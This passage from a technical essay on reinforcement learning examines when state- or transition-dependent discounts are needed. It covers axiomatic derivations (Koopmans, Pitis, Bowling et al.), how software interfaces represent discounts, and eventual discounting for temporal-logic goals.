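One objection is that variable discounts add nothing new, because a chance of ending has the same effect on expected value as a discount. Su and colleagues' construction for a constant γ can also be applied to each transition separately. In the hospital, the robot would reach X with probability 0.1 after asking the nurse and 0.9 otherwise, and the episode would end whenever it did not reach X. Without a discount, the four policies would again be worth 9, 4, 3 and 0.

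The calculation is correct, but it changes the environment. In the real hospital, the robot reaches X every time. A designer can add extra endings to a simulator but can't make a real robot's shift end nine times out of ten when it asks for help. Each discount function would also need its own simulator, whereas White's tasks can all share one environment.

*Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) points to another difference between treating a constant γ as a discount and treating it as a probability of continuing. Both versions have the same optimal policy, but a learner usually knows the discount, while it has to estimate the probability of continuing from data.

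Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what Alice can change. Variable discounts give her new rankings if the environment is fixed, as it is in Abel and colleagues' results on expressible tasks, but not if she can choose the transition probabilities.

The reverse translation shows more clearly why a constant isn't enough. If the chance of ending depends on the state or the action, a constant discount generally can't reproduce it, as both *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* and Dewanto and Gallagher note. A discount attached to transitions can. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the chance that an outside observer stops the agent depends on the costs C that the agent has built up so far. The discount is

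γ = 1 − ρ(C − b),

where ρ gives the probability of being stopped and b shifts the level of cost at which stopping becomes likely. C has to be part of the state for this to work. In this case the discount describes a fact about the world, whereas in the nurse example it describes what Alice cares about.

The chance of ending can also depend on time. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) studies this case in continuous time and finds that the values and the optimal policy then depend on time too. To write such a task in White's form, a designer would have to include time in the state.

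### Whether a reset belongs to the task or the world

In White's chain, the move from s3 back to s1 is part of the environment, and the discount of zero on that move is part of the task. The Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium instead defines termination as reaching a terminal state that is part of the environment's definition. After an episode ends, the user's program has to call a reset function. The agent never experiences the reset as a transition.

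When the discount is 0, this choice has no effect on any value, because nothing after the ending counts. It does matter for soft termination. If the last transition of an episode has a discount of 0.1, its value depends partly on where the agent goes next, so the reset has to be a transition to a real start state. White's approach also allows one task to end at a transition while another continues through it. A taxi could learn the cost of the current trip with a discount of 0 at the drop-off, and at the same time learn to prepare for the next passenger with a discount of 0.99 there.

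This description suits simulators and work that repeats, such as driving one passenger after another. It fits less well when someone has to carry a robot back to its starting point, which takes time and effort that the single transition leaves out. If the robot breaks, there may be no next episode.

Time limits don't fit well either. Suppose a training program stops the agent in s2 because time has run out and puts it back in s1. If the program records this as a transition from s2 to s1, a discount of 0 wrongly treats the time limit as a termination, and a discount of 1 makes the value of s2 depend on s1, even though the agent's action didn't lead there. The algorithm should still bootstrap from s2, and it has to leave the reset out of its updates.

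White discusses time limits only as a matter of experimental design. A limit on each episode can penalise an algorithm that needs many steps to reach the goal at first but learns quickly afterwards. White suggests limiting the total number of steps instead, which treats episodic and continuing tasks alike.

### Discounts in software interfaces

Some libraries do report a discount with every step. In DeepMind's *dm_env* (2019), an interface for reinforcement-learning environments, the environment returns observations, rewards and discounts. TensorFlow's *tf_agents.trajectories.TimeStep* has the same fields and also labels each step as the first, a middle or the last one of a sequence. The label and the discount together can distinguish four situations:

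| Label | Discount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0 | The task has ended |
| Last | Usual value | Data collection has stopped, but the task hasn't ended |
| Middle | 0 | One episode ends and the agent moves straight into the next, as in White's chain |
| Middle | 0.1 | Soft termination |

Gymnasium's two flags distinguish the first two situations, but they can't represent a discount of 0.1. A designer who wants soft termination has to add the discount in separate code. The driving simulator Waymax, from the self-driving company Waymo, also has a discount field.

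The Farama Foundation leaves the discount out of Gym on the grounds that Gym should describe only the environment, and so treats the discount as a setting of the learning algorithm. But Gym's environments return the reward, which is part of the task, and a discount of zero that marks the end of an episode is part of the task too. DeepMind's interface allows such discounts, but the environment program supplies them along with the reward. A designer who wants to give two robots different tasks in the same office therefore has to write two versions of the program, or a layer of code that replaces both the rewards and the discounts.

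## Which preferences require a variable discount

Alice needed a variable discount in the nurse example because the dose mattered less to her after one action than after the other. To find out which preferences require one, several researchers have listed conditions (axioms) that a reasonable preference should satisfy and derived the discount from them. The discount is either a single constant or a separate number for each action or transition, depending on the axioms.

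### The case for a constant

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considers programs that list what someone will consume in each period of an infinite future, without any uncertainty. His most important postulate here is stationarity, which says that if two programs start with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which program is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises the case for constant discounting as stationarity plus impatience, a preference for earlier rewards. Koopmans instead derives impatience from his postulates, at least for broad classes of programs.

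A short calculation shows how stationarity produces a constant. Suppose the utility of a program x₀, x₁, x₂, … is a weighted sum:

w₀u(x₀) + w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + …

Adding the same consumption to the start of two consumption programs delays each program by one period, so the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … apply to it instead of w₀, w₁, w₂, …. Both sets of weights have to rank the programs the same way, so they must be proportional, which means each weight is the same multiple γ of the one before. γ must be below 1 for a constant program to have finite utility.

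The weighted sum is also an assumption. Koopmans derives it by requiring that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later. Pitis objects that independence between periods excludes cases where what happens in one period changes how much another matters, as asking the nurse changed how much the dose mattered. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, in *Koopman's Constant Discounting for Intertemporal Choice*, also point out that Koopmans's analysis implied that utility is bounded, which he hadn't foreseen. Whether a discount can exceed 1 depends on a similar assumption.

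### What Alice has to rank

Pitis looks for axioms that suit an agent acting under uncertainty. He asks the designer to rank prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a complete policy that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Ranking trajectories wouldn't be enough, because a trajectory shows only what happened. If the robot risked entering a dangerous corridor but didn't enter it, Alice would have to guess how it would have behaved there in order to judge the run. Ranking policies without starting states wouldn't be enough either, because one policy might be better than another when the robot starts in one part of the hospital and worse when it starts elsewhere.

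He also assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events. This assumption looks wrong if, say, the nurse has already given the medicine. To address this, he enlarges the state so that two histories count as the same state only if they lead to the same preferences about the future. However, even a finite environment may then have uncountably many states.

### Four axioms about chance

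Four of the seven axioms are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, applied to lotteries that assign probabilities to several prospects. Of these, Pitis argues only for asymmetry and takes the other three from decision theory.

Asymmetry means that Alice can't prefer p to q and also q to p. A ranking of trajectories alone or policies alone could violate asymmetry, because her preference could change with details that those descriptions leave out but prospects include.

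Negative transitivity means that if p isn't better than q, and q isn't better than r, then p isn't better than r. This excludes options that Alice can't compare. Suppose she can't say whether a robot that protects patients' privacy is better or worse than one that responds faster. If the first robot's privacy improves slightly, she prefers it to the original version but may still be unable to compare it with the faster robot. The axiom rules this out, because it implies that the improved robot isn't better than the original. One could reply that incomplete preferences can usually be completed, in more than one way, but the reward will then rank pairs on which Alice has no opinion.

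Independence means that if Alice prefers p to q, she still prefers p when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third prospect. A preference that limits an average can violate this. Suppose she wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that average energy use is at most 10 units. Plan A makes 4 deliveries and uses 10 units, while plan B makes 10 deliveries and uses 12 units. Plan B exceeds the limit, so she prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays idle and uses no energy. Plan A then averages 2 deliveries and 5 units, while plan B averages 5 deliveries and 6 units. Both are within the limit, so she prefers B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney, gives a similar counterexample.

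The usual defence of independence is to ask what Alice wants after the toss. If the coin sends the robot to work, she prefers A again and regrets having chosen B. Bowling and colleagues find this kind of inconsistency much harder to accept than a violation of independence itself. Still, a hospital with a monthly energy budget does face a limit on an average, and the designer may reasonably conclude that a single reward is unsuitable.

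Continuity means that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then a gamble between p and r is still better than q when the chance of r is small enough. Someone who thinks no gain in speed justifies any risk to a patient's life will reject this. But Alice accepts some tiny risk whenever she lets the robot move. If she wants one goal to have absolute priority, she can drop continuity and use several utilities. Bowling and colleagues trace this approach to a 1953 report by Hausner.

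Alice's preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when each prospect can be assigned a utility U such that she ranks lotteries by their average utility. Only the zero and the unit of U are arbitrary.

### Three axioms about plans

The other three axioms concern behaviour over time. One of them, the irrelevance of unrealizable actions, requires Alice to be indifferent between two policies that produce the same random process from the starting state. Some of Abel and colleagues' tasks violate this, because their good and bad policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. Alice might care about such a state in case her model of the hospital is wrong. If she does, she should give the robot some chance of reaching it in the model, and the two policies will then produce different processes.

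Suppose the robot is about to take action a in state s, and Alice prefers that it follow policy Π afterwards instead of Ω. Dynamic consistency requires that she still prefer Π just after the action, before she learns which state comes next.

People often change their preference between two rewards as the dates approach, which a constant γ does not allow. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t days away by 1 + t, produces this reversal. At first the $100 is worth $0.99 and the $110 is worth $1.08, but on day 100 they are worth $100 and $55. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the discount factor for one more day of waiting rises under this rule from 1/2 at first to 10/11 after nine days.

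The reply is that Alice is designing an agent and doesn't have to copy a habit that makes it abandon its own plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) acknowledges that independence and dynamic consistency are disputed, but notes that the standard reinforcement-learning model is more restrictive than these two conditions require. Dynamic consistency also allows an agent to take the past into account. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines a version of dynamic consistency with preferences that depend on a running summary of earlier events.

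Horizon continuity requires that the utility of following Π for n steps and then switching to Ω approach the utility of following Π forever as n grows. Pitis argues that without some condition of this kind, outcomes over a finite time would mean little in an infinite task.

Average reward violates horizon continuity because an agent that follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω gets Ω's long-run average however large n is, so the utility never approaches Π's. Undiscounted episodic tasks can violate it too. In the corridor with a reward of 1 at the bottom exit and γ = 1, shuttling for n steps and then leaving by that exit is worth 1 for every n, but shuttling forever is worth 0. Pitis states that undiscounted episodic tasks satisfy all seven axioms, but this is true only if every policy eventually ends the episode.

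### From dynamic consistency to a discount

For a given state s and action a, Alice can rank what follows the action either by U(s, aΠ), before she acts, or by the average of U(s′, Π) over the next states s′, just after she acts. Dynamic consistency implies that the two rankings are the same, for lotteries as well as for single policies.

Two utilities that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. To see why, take the best and worst of several continuations. Alice is indifferent between any other continuation and some gamble on these two, with probability c of getting the best. Both utilities must therefore place that continuation a fraction c of the way from the worst to the best, which makes one a straight-line function of the other:

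U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant R is the reward and the slope Γ is the discount. Γ is positive because the two rankings are in the same order. Each state-action pair has its own line, and the axioms don't require the slopes to be equal.

Koopmans's independence between periods would make the discounts equal. Suppose one pair of opening actions has discounts 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. The future has a weight of 0.81 after the first pair and 0.09 after the second, so a good enough future could reverse Alice's ranking of the two openings. The discounts must be the same to rule this out for every possible future.

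### The Cliff Example

Pitis gives an example in which the slopes have to differ. An agent walks forever along a cliff with parallel low, middle and high paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table lists the utilities of seven routes next to their values under the only reward that fits the best routes at γ = 0.9.

| Route | Utility | Value at constant γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
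| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle for one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |
| High, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High for one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |

The constant discount puts staying on the middle path above staying on the high path, the reverse of the order given by the utilities, and changing γ doesn't fix this. One step on the middle path followed by a jump worth 80 must be worth 70, so the reward for that step is 70 − 80γ. Likewise, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 70γ. The middle step's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so over an infinite walk the middle path is worth 10 more at every γ, when it should be worth 50 less.

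With its own discount, each path has two unknowns instead of one. On the high path, R + 70Γ = 60 and R + 50Γ = 50, so Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. On the middle path, R + 80Γ = 70 and R + 0Γ = 0, so Γ = 0.875 and R = 0. Pitis's supplement completes the solution:

| Move | Reward at constant γ = 0.9 | Reward with variable discount | Variable discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
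| Stay on middle | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

The order of the seven routes alone wouldn't require a variable discount. With a fixed γ of 0.9, rewards of 12, −8, −20, −20 and 0 for the five moves put the routes in the right order, but the gaps between their values differ from Alice's. Those gaps matter if Alice also ranks gambles. For example, she is indifferent between staying high forever and a gamble with equal chances of taking the low or the middle path forever.

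With one more route, a constant discount cannot reproduce even the order of Alice's preferences. Spending two steps on the middle path before jumping has utility 0.875 × 70 = 61.25, more than the 60 for spending one step on the high path before jumping down twice. Both routes consist of one step followed by a route worth 70, so with a constant discount the middle step must have the larger reward. Staying on the middle path forever would then be better than staying on the high path forever, but Alice prefers the high path. This rules out a constant discount for the three states of the example, though extra states that count the steps would give her more freedom.

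### Discounts above 1

Nothing in the derivation keeps Γ below 1. In another version of the example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle one, and staying high has a discount of 1.2. If the agent keeps trying until it trips and then jumps to the low path, its utility satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80),

so U = 182.5. The utility is finite because the agent stays on the high path only half the time, so each further attempt has 0.6 times the weight of the one before.

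Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 derived the same formula but concluded that the discount can't exceed 1. Pitis explains that they assigned every trajectory a utility and assumed that these utilities are bounded. Suppose two continuations differ by 1 in utility. If the agent first repeats an action with a discount of 1.2, the difference grows to 38 after 20 repetitions and to about 83 million after 100, so the utilities can't be bounded.

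Pitis replies that only prospects need a utility. He adds that even if every possible trajectory had to have a bounded utility, an agent might be unable to repeat the action, just as a chess player can't repeat an opening move. The second argument doesn't cover his own example, where the agent has some chance of staying high for any finite number of steps and the utilities of those runs have no upper limit. To accept the example, Alice has to accept outcomes whose values have no upper limit but whose probabilities shrink fast enough to keep the average finite.

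Horizon continuity replaces the limit on each discount. Pitis shows that in a finite environment, under a technical condition, the expected product of the discounts shrinks to 0 under every policy that depends only on the current state. A loop can therefore have discounts of 1.2 and 0.7, which multiply the weight of the future by 0.84 each round, but not 1.2 and 0.9, which multiply it by 1.08. This requirement resembles the eventual discounting that makes repeated updates converge, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar condition in economics.

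In a deterministic environment, a discount above 1 may only reflect the units used to measure utility. An agent never chooses between prospects that start in different states, so Pitis has to imagine such a choice, made before anyone knows the starting state. If we ignore these comparisons, we can measure utility in a different unit in each state without changing any choice the agent faces. In the loop with discounts of 1.2 and 0.7, suitable units turn both into 0.917, the square root of their product, 0.84. The same method brings every discount down to 1 or less in any finite deterministic environment where the discounts around each loop multiply to less than 1. Changing the units can't change the product around a loop, so the 0.5 and 0.875 in the Cliff Example remain different. The 1.2 for an agent that might trip also remains, because that step can lead straight back to the same state.

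Discounts above 1 can cause trouble for agents that choose partly at random. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, studies a common type of policy that gives better actions a higher probability and counts the ability to choose as a bonus. The bonus violates independence, because the agent values its own random choice above the average value of the outcomes. Pitis therefore applies independence to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own choices.

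In his example, the safe action gives 10 with a discount of 0.5, and the risky one gives −25 with a discount of 2. Always choosing the safe action is best and is worth 20. But this type of policy always gives the risky action some probability, and the equation for its value has no finite solution when β is below about 0.38. Horizon continuity excludes the example because an agent that always took the risky action would double the weight of the future at every step. A designer who sets discounts by hand therefore has to check even policies that the agent should never follow.

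### The best policy doesn't reveal the discount

A constant discount can still reproduce the best behaviour. Pitis proves that for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is exactly one reward that gives the best policy its correct utility from every state, and gives each action its correct utility if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Write U\* for these utilities. The reward is

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[U\*(s′)].

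Adding γ times the value of the next state to the reward gives U\*(s, a), so the best action in each state stays the same. Pitis calls the result the optimizing MDP (Markov decision process, here an environment with a reward and a constant discount). It reproduces the best policies and their values, whereas the 0/−1 reward for allowed actions reproduces only the policies.

The constant-discount rewards in the Cliff Example are those of the optimizing MDP at γ = 0.9. They give the right value to any route that makes one mistake and then acts optimally, such as one with a single step on the middle path, but the wrong value when the agent keeps making the mistake. Under these rewards, staying high and staying on the middle path are each worth 100 less than the best route from the same path. By Alice's utilities, they are worth 20 and 80 less, respectively.

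Pitis derives a formula that converts between a policy's shortfall in the optimizing MDP and its shortfall in Alice's utilities, but the conversion depends on the policy's discounts. A policy that does better in the optimizing MDP therefore isn't guaranteed to do better by Alice's utilities unless it is optimal.

If a perfect agent's behaviour satisfies the axioms, some reward explains it at any constant γ, so one can't tell from watching it whether Alice's preferences need a variable discount. To find out, one has to ask her to compare imperfect policies.

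### Deriving the discount from trajectories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add a single axiom to the four of expected utility. They rank lotteries over finite trajectories, and require that putting the same past in front of two lotteries not change which is better. They call this memorylessness. By the same straight-line argument as before, each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), and the utility of t followed by a trajectory τ is

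u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

The multiplier here may depend on the next state, whereas Pitis's Γ depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, with discounts of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Policy Π is worth 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while Ω is worth 0 and 12. After the action but before the next state is known, Ω is better on average, by 6 to 5. Before the action, the discounts make Π better, by 4.5 to 0.6. This reversal violates Pitis's dynamic consistency, because he compares policies before the agent learns the next state. It doesn't violate memorylessness, which applies to comparisons made after a particular transition.

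Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give an additivity axiom that makes every multiplier 1. It implies that Alice can judge each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. If she also cares only about where a trajectory starts and ends, as in chess or a swimming race but not in gymnastics, its utility is the difference between two numbers, one for each of those states. They treat a constant discount as part of the environment, as the chance that the episode ends.

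### An axiom that contains the discount

Bowling and colleagues take a broader view, in which a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. It doesn't mention the environment, which only determines which histories can occur. Their additional axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, assigns a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 to each transition t. For any distributions A and B, Alice must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

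- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Putting t first multiplies the difference in utility between A and B by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, each lottery gives its two outcomes equal chances, and Alice doesn't mind which history the transition delays. If γ(t) is 0.5, the transition halves the difference.

They prove that a preference satisfies this axiom and the four of expected utility if and only if there is a reward r(t) such that

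u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. The main step is short. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write out the indifference as an equation between average utilities. The formula follows, with r(t) as the utility of the transition on its own.

As in White's description of tasks, a constant γ(t) below 1 gives discounted reward, and a γ(t) that repeatedly takes the value 0 divides experience into episodes. Setting γ(t) to 1 everywhere gives total or average reward.

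Average reward fits because Bowling and colleagues compare policies over longer and longer histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its total reward so far is never lower. With the two eleven-step loops from the earlier example, the late loop stays ahead from step 22 onwards. When two policies have equal averages, their totals can still rank them, so leaving the corridor for a reward of 1 ranks above shuttling. Some pairs remain unranked, such as a policy whose totals alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and one whose totals alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, because neither stays ahead.

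Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that recovers each transition's reward and discount from Alice's comparisons. It finds the odds at which she is indifferent between a history and a gamble on the best and worst histories, and uses those odds to calculate the history's utility. If a transition t has utility 1 and the same transition twice in a row has utility 1.9, then its discount γ(t) must be 0.9. A transition with a reward of 0 would need a different comparison, because repeating it is also worth 0 whatever its discount.

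### How much the axiom assumes

Temporal γ-Indifference contains γ(t), so a few lines of algebra turn the axiom into the formula and back. It therefore gives little independent reason to think that a transition should scale all later differences by one number. Memorylessness gives such a reason without including a number in its statement, and the multiplier then follows from expected utility. Temporal γ-Indifference adds the requirement that the multiplier be between 0 and 1. Meyer and Epstein argued for the upper limit from bounded utility, while Bowling and colleagues assume it.

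This is less of a defect if the aim, as in their paper, is to say exactly which preferences a reward and a discount can express. The axiom also helps locate what makes a preference impossible to express this way. The lamp task, for example, violates the axiom whatever the values of γ(t), because a discount can't reverse a preference.

Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but their proof covers only positive values, and the equivalence fails at 0. In White's chain, the move from s3 back to s1 has a discount of 0. Before that move, Alice is indifferent between behaviours in the next episode, but after it she prefers some to others. This violates both memorylessness and dynamic consistency. Under the axioms of Pitis or of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an episode can end in an absorbing state, where every continuation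 is equally good, but not with a reset that the agent experiences as a transition.

### Histories or prospects

The choice between ranking histories and ranking prospects affects how Alice can state her preferences. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* repeats the objection that people often judge a history partly by what might have happened, so their judgements may violate asymmetry or independence. If a robot runs through a crowded ward without hitting anyone, the history contains no accident, but Alice may still consider it bad because the robot could have hit someone.

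Much of this objection no longer applies if the history records enough. If the history shows the crowd and the robot's speed, Alice can give a low reward to running in a crowd, whether or not an accident follows. Pitis admits that ranking prospects has a practical drawback, since there is no obvious way to ask people about them. Each prospect includes what the agent would do in every situation it might meet, so it can't be shown as a video the way a history can.

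People judging a video may also consider what they expect to happen after it ends. A clip that ends with the robot at the door of the ward looks better than one with the same rewards that ends in the basement. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models such judgements as the rewards in the clip plus the value that people expect from its last state. If Alice's team fitted rewards and discounts using only the steps shown, it would mistake people's beliefs about what the robot will do next for part of the goal.

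## Goals that no single constant discount states correctly

Designers often start from a goal in words, such as reaching the exit, staying off the wet floor or returning regularly to the charger. In a known environment, the 0/−1 reward for allowed actions makes the right policy optimal at any γ strictly between 0 and 1, but the designer has to work out the right actions first. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) want a specification that works in every environment, as a program works on every input. They compare the reward to the program, the environment to its input and the policy to its output. For some ordinary goals, no constant discount below 1 works in every environment if the designer can only reward or penalise reaching certain states.

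### Reaching a goal with the highest probability

Suppose we want a robot to reach a hospital ward with the highest possible probability, however long it takes. It gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A shortcut gets it there on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck. The long way always gets it there, but n steps later. The shortcut has a value of 0.9 and the long way has a value of γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the shortcut has the higher value once n reaches 11, even though the long way is more likely to get the robot to the ward. The same happens at n = 106 for γ = 0.999 and at n = 1,054 for γ = 0.9999. Any γ below 1 gives the wrong choice when the delay is long enough, and a larger reward for arriving doesn't help because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

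When there is no discounting and the episode ends on arrival, the return is 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A policy's value therefore equals its probability of reaching the ward, whatever the environment.

A Markov reward with γ below 1 sometimes can't rank policies by their probability of eventually reaching a goal, even in a single known environment. Suppose the robot stands outside the ward and enters with probability ε on each step. Every policy with ε above 0 eventually enters with probability 1, so these policies should all tie and rank above the policy with ε = 0, which never enters. But with γ below 1, a tiny change in a policy can only change its value by a tiny amount. If all the policies with ε above 0 have the same value, the policy with ε = 0 must have that value too, so it can't rank below them.

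Subramani and colleagues use this kind of jump to compare Markov rewards with linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They prove that LTL and average reward can both express a policy ordering that no Markov reward can express at any γ below 1. But LTL can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because a run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so each of these policies succeeds with probability 0 or 1.

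Without a discount, the agent also has no reason to hurry. In the corridor with the bottom exit as the goal, moving up from cell 2 is as good as moving down, because the agent can still turn round later and be certain of reaching the exit. If it always breaks the tie by moving up, it never gets there. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) break such ties in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by choosing at random among all actions with the highest probability of success. In the corridor, this gets the agent to the exit with probability 1.

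### Avoiding a bad state on the way

Littman and colleagues give an example in which the agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ has probability 1−p of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, and otherwise leads to a bad state that the agent can't leave. Since a₁ never succeeds, a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

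The goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in a bad state costs r. Leaving out a factor of γ that both values share, the two actions are worth

a₁: γ − r

a₂: (1−p)γ − pr/(1−γ).

The value of a₂ is higher when r(1 − p/(1−γ)) > pγ. At γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, this holds for any penalty r above 0.16. At p = 0.3, the factor multiplying r is negative, so no penalty can make a₂ the better choice. The designer could still get a₂ by giving the agent a reward of more than 0.48 for each step in a bad state, but Littman and colleagues point out that this amounts to rewarding it for bumping into things.

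A suitable penalty exists only if p is below 1−γ. This limit is 0.2 at γ = 0.8 but only 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so raising γ makes the problem worse. If a designer raises γ to make the agent take a slow but certain route, there may no longer be a penalty that keeps the agent out of the bad state.

The penalty depends on how often the agent visits bad states, but the goal depends only on whether it visits any. Littman and colleagues solve this by recording in the state whether the agent has already entered a bad state. Another solution is to end the episode with a return of 0 at the first bad state and use a discount of 1 until then. Action a₁ is then worth 0 and a₂ is worth 1−p, which are their probabilities of success.

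### Visiting good states forever

Some goals are never finished. A patrol robot might have to keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs, so a run succeeds only if it visits the charger infinitely often.

Software can turn more complicated instructions into goals of this form. It translates an LTL formula into an automaton, which tracks progress on the task, and adds the automaton's current state to the agent's state. A run then satisfies the formula if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if it wakes the baby. The automaton for this task has 47 states, so a grid of 20 cells becomes an environment of 940 states.

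An obvious reward is 1 for each visit to a good state, but this makes the agent care how often it visits. In an example from Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, action A leads to a good state on every second step forever. Action B leads with probability α to a good state on every step, and otherwise to a trap. A always succeeds, so it is the right choice, but the discounted values are

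A: 1/(1−γ²)

B: α/(1−γ).

B has the higher value when α is above 1/(1+γ). This threshold is about 0.67 at γ = 0.5 and just above 0.50 at γ = 0.99. Voloshin and colleagues state that B has the higher value at every γ once α exceeds 1/2, but their equation gives that threshold only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Their main point still holds, because for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, some α below 1 gives the risky action the higher value.

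Average reward has the same problem, since A averages ½ per step and B averages α. Hahn and colleagues describe a similar case. A policy that is certain to reach a good transition every ten steps is better for this kind of goal than one that, with equal probability, either reaches a good transition on every step or never reaches one. However, the second policy has five times the average reward.

### Two discounts instead of one

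Bozkurt and colleagues use one discount in good states and another everywhere else. In the simplest version, time between visits doesn't count at all:

| State | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 − g | g |
| Any other | 0 | 1 |

The number g is strictly between 0 and 1. Each visit multiplies the weight of later visits by g, however many steps pass between them, so a run with N visits has the return

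(1−g)(1 + g + g² + … + gᴺ⁻¹) = 1 − gᴺ.

A run with endless visits has a return of 1. The value of a policy is therefore its probability of endless visits, plus something extra for runs that visit good states for a while and then stop. This extra part shrinks to 0 as g approaches 1:

| Visits | Return at g = 0.9 | Return at g = 0.99 | Return at g = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
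| 10 | 0.65 | 0.096 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Endless | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the example from Voloshin and colleagues, A and B are now worth their probabilities of success, 1 and α, for every value of g.

How close g must be to 1 depends on the environment. Since 1 − gᴺ is at most (1−g)N, the extra part is at most 1−g times the average number of visits in runs that eventually stop visiting. Hahn and colleagues derive a threshold for g from this inequality. Suppose the best policies are at least 0.01 more likely to succeed than any other deterministic policy, and no such policy averages more than 50 good transitions before it enters the region where it will stay. Then any g above 1 − 0.01/50 = 0.9998 makes only the best policies optimal.

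Voloshin and colleagues, who call the method "eventual discounting", bound the loss at any g instead. The policy that is optimal under the two discounts falls short of the highest possible probability by at most 2·ln(1/g) times the largest average number of visits in failed runs. If that average is 50 and g = 0.9999, the loss is at most 0.01. The largest average should cover only deterministic policies, because a policy that steps into a trap with a tiny probability at each visit can make the average arbitrarily large.

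Hahn and colleagues get the same values without a discount. After every good transition, their agent moves to a final state with probability 1−g, and it gets reward only for reaching that state. This applies the earlier equivalence between a discount and a chance of ending to good transitions only. If the final state gives a reward of 1 on every step, the average reward also equals the probability of reaching it, so average reward can express the goal once the environment includes this state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* examines how algorithms that maximise average reward can learn such goals in continuing tasks.

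Hahn and colleagues show that if some policy is certain to succeed, any g strictly between 0 and 1 is enough in theory, because only policies certain to succeed have a value of exactly 1. They tested this on a model with a single decision. The wrong action leads through a chain of good transitions to a region with none, while the right action leads through a chain with none to a region where good transitions continue forever. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each g and averaged five runs. When g was low, Q-learning estimated equal values for both actions and chose between them at random, so it succeeded half the time. At higher values of g it chose the right action, but its estimate for the wrong one reached the correct value of 0 only at g = 0.9999.

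### Why practical versions discount everywhere

A discount of exactly 1 between visits makes the values harder to learn. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show this with three states. From the first, the agent can move to a good state or to a state that isn't good, and in either case it stays there forever. The values of the two final states must satisfy

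v(good) = 1 − g + g·v(good)

v(other) = v(other).

The only solution to the first equation is 1, but every number solves the second. The correct value in the second is 0, since the agent never collects any reward there. If a learning algorithm starts with an estimate of 2 for that value, its update target is also 2, so it never corrects the estimate and keeps choosing the wrong state. Bozkurt and colleagues note that Q-learning can fail in the same way if all its estimates start at 1.

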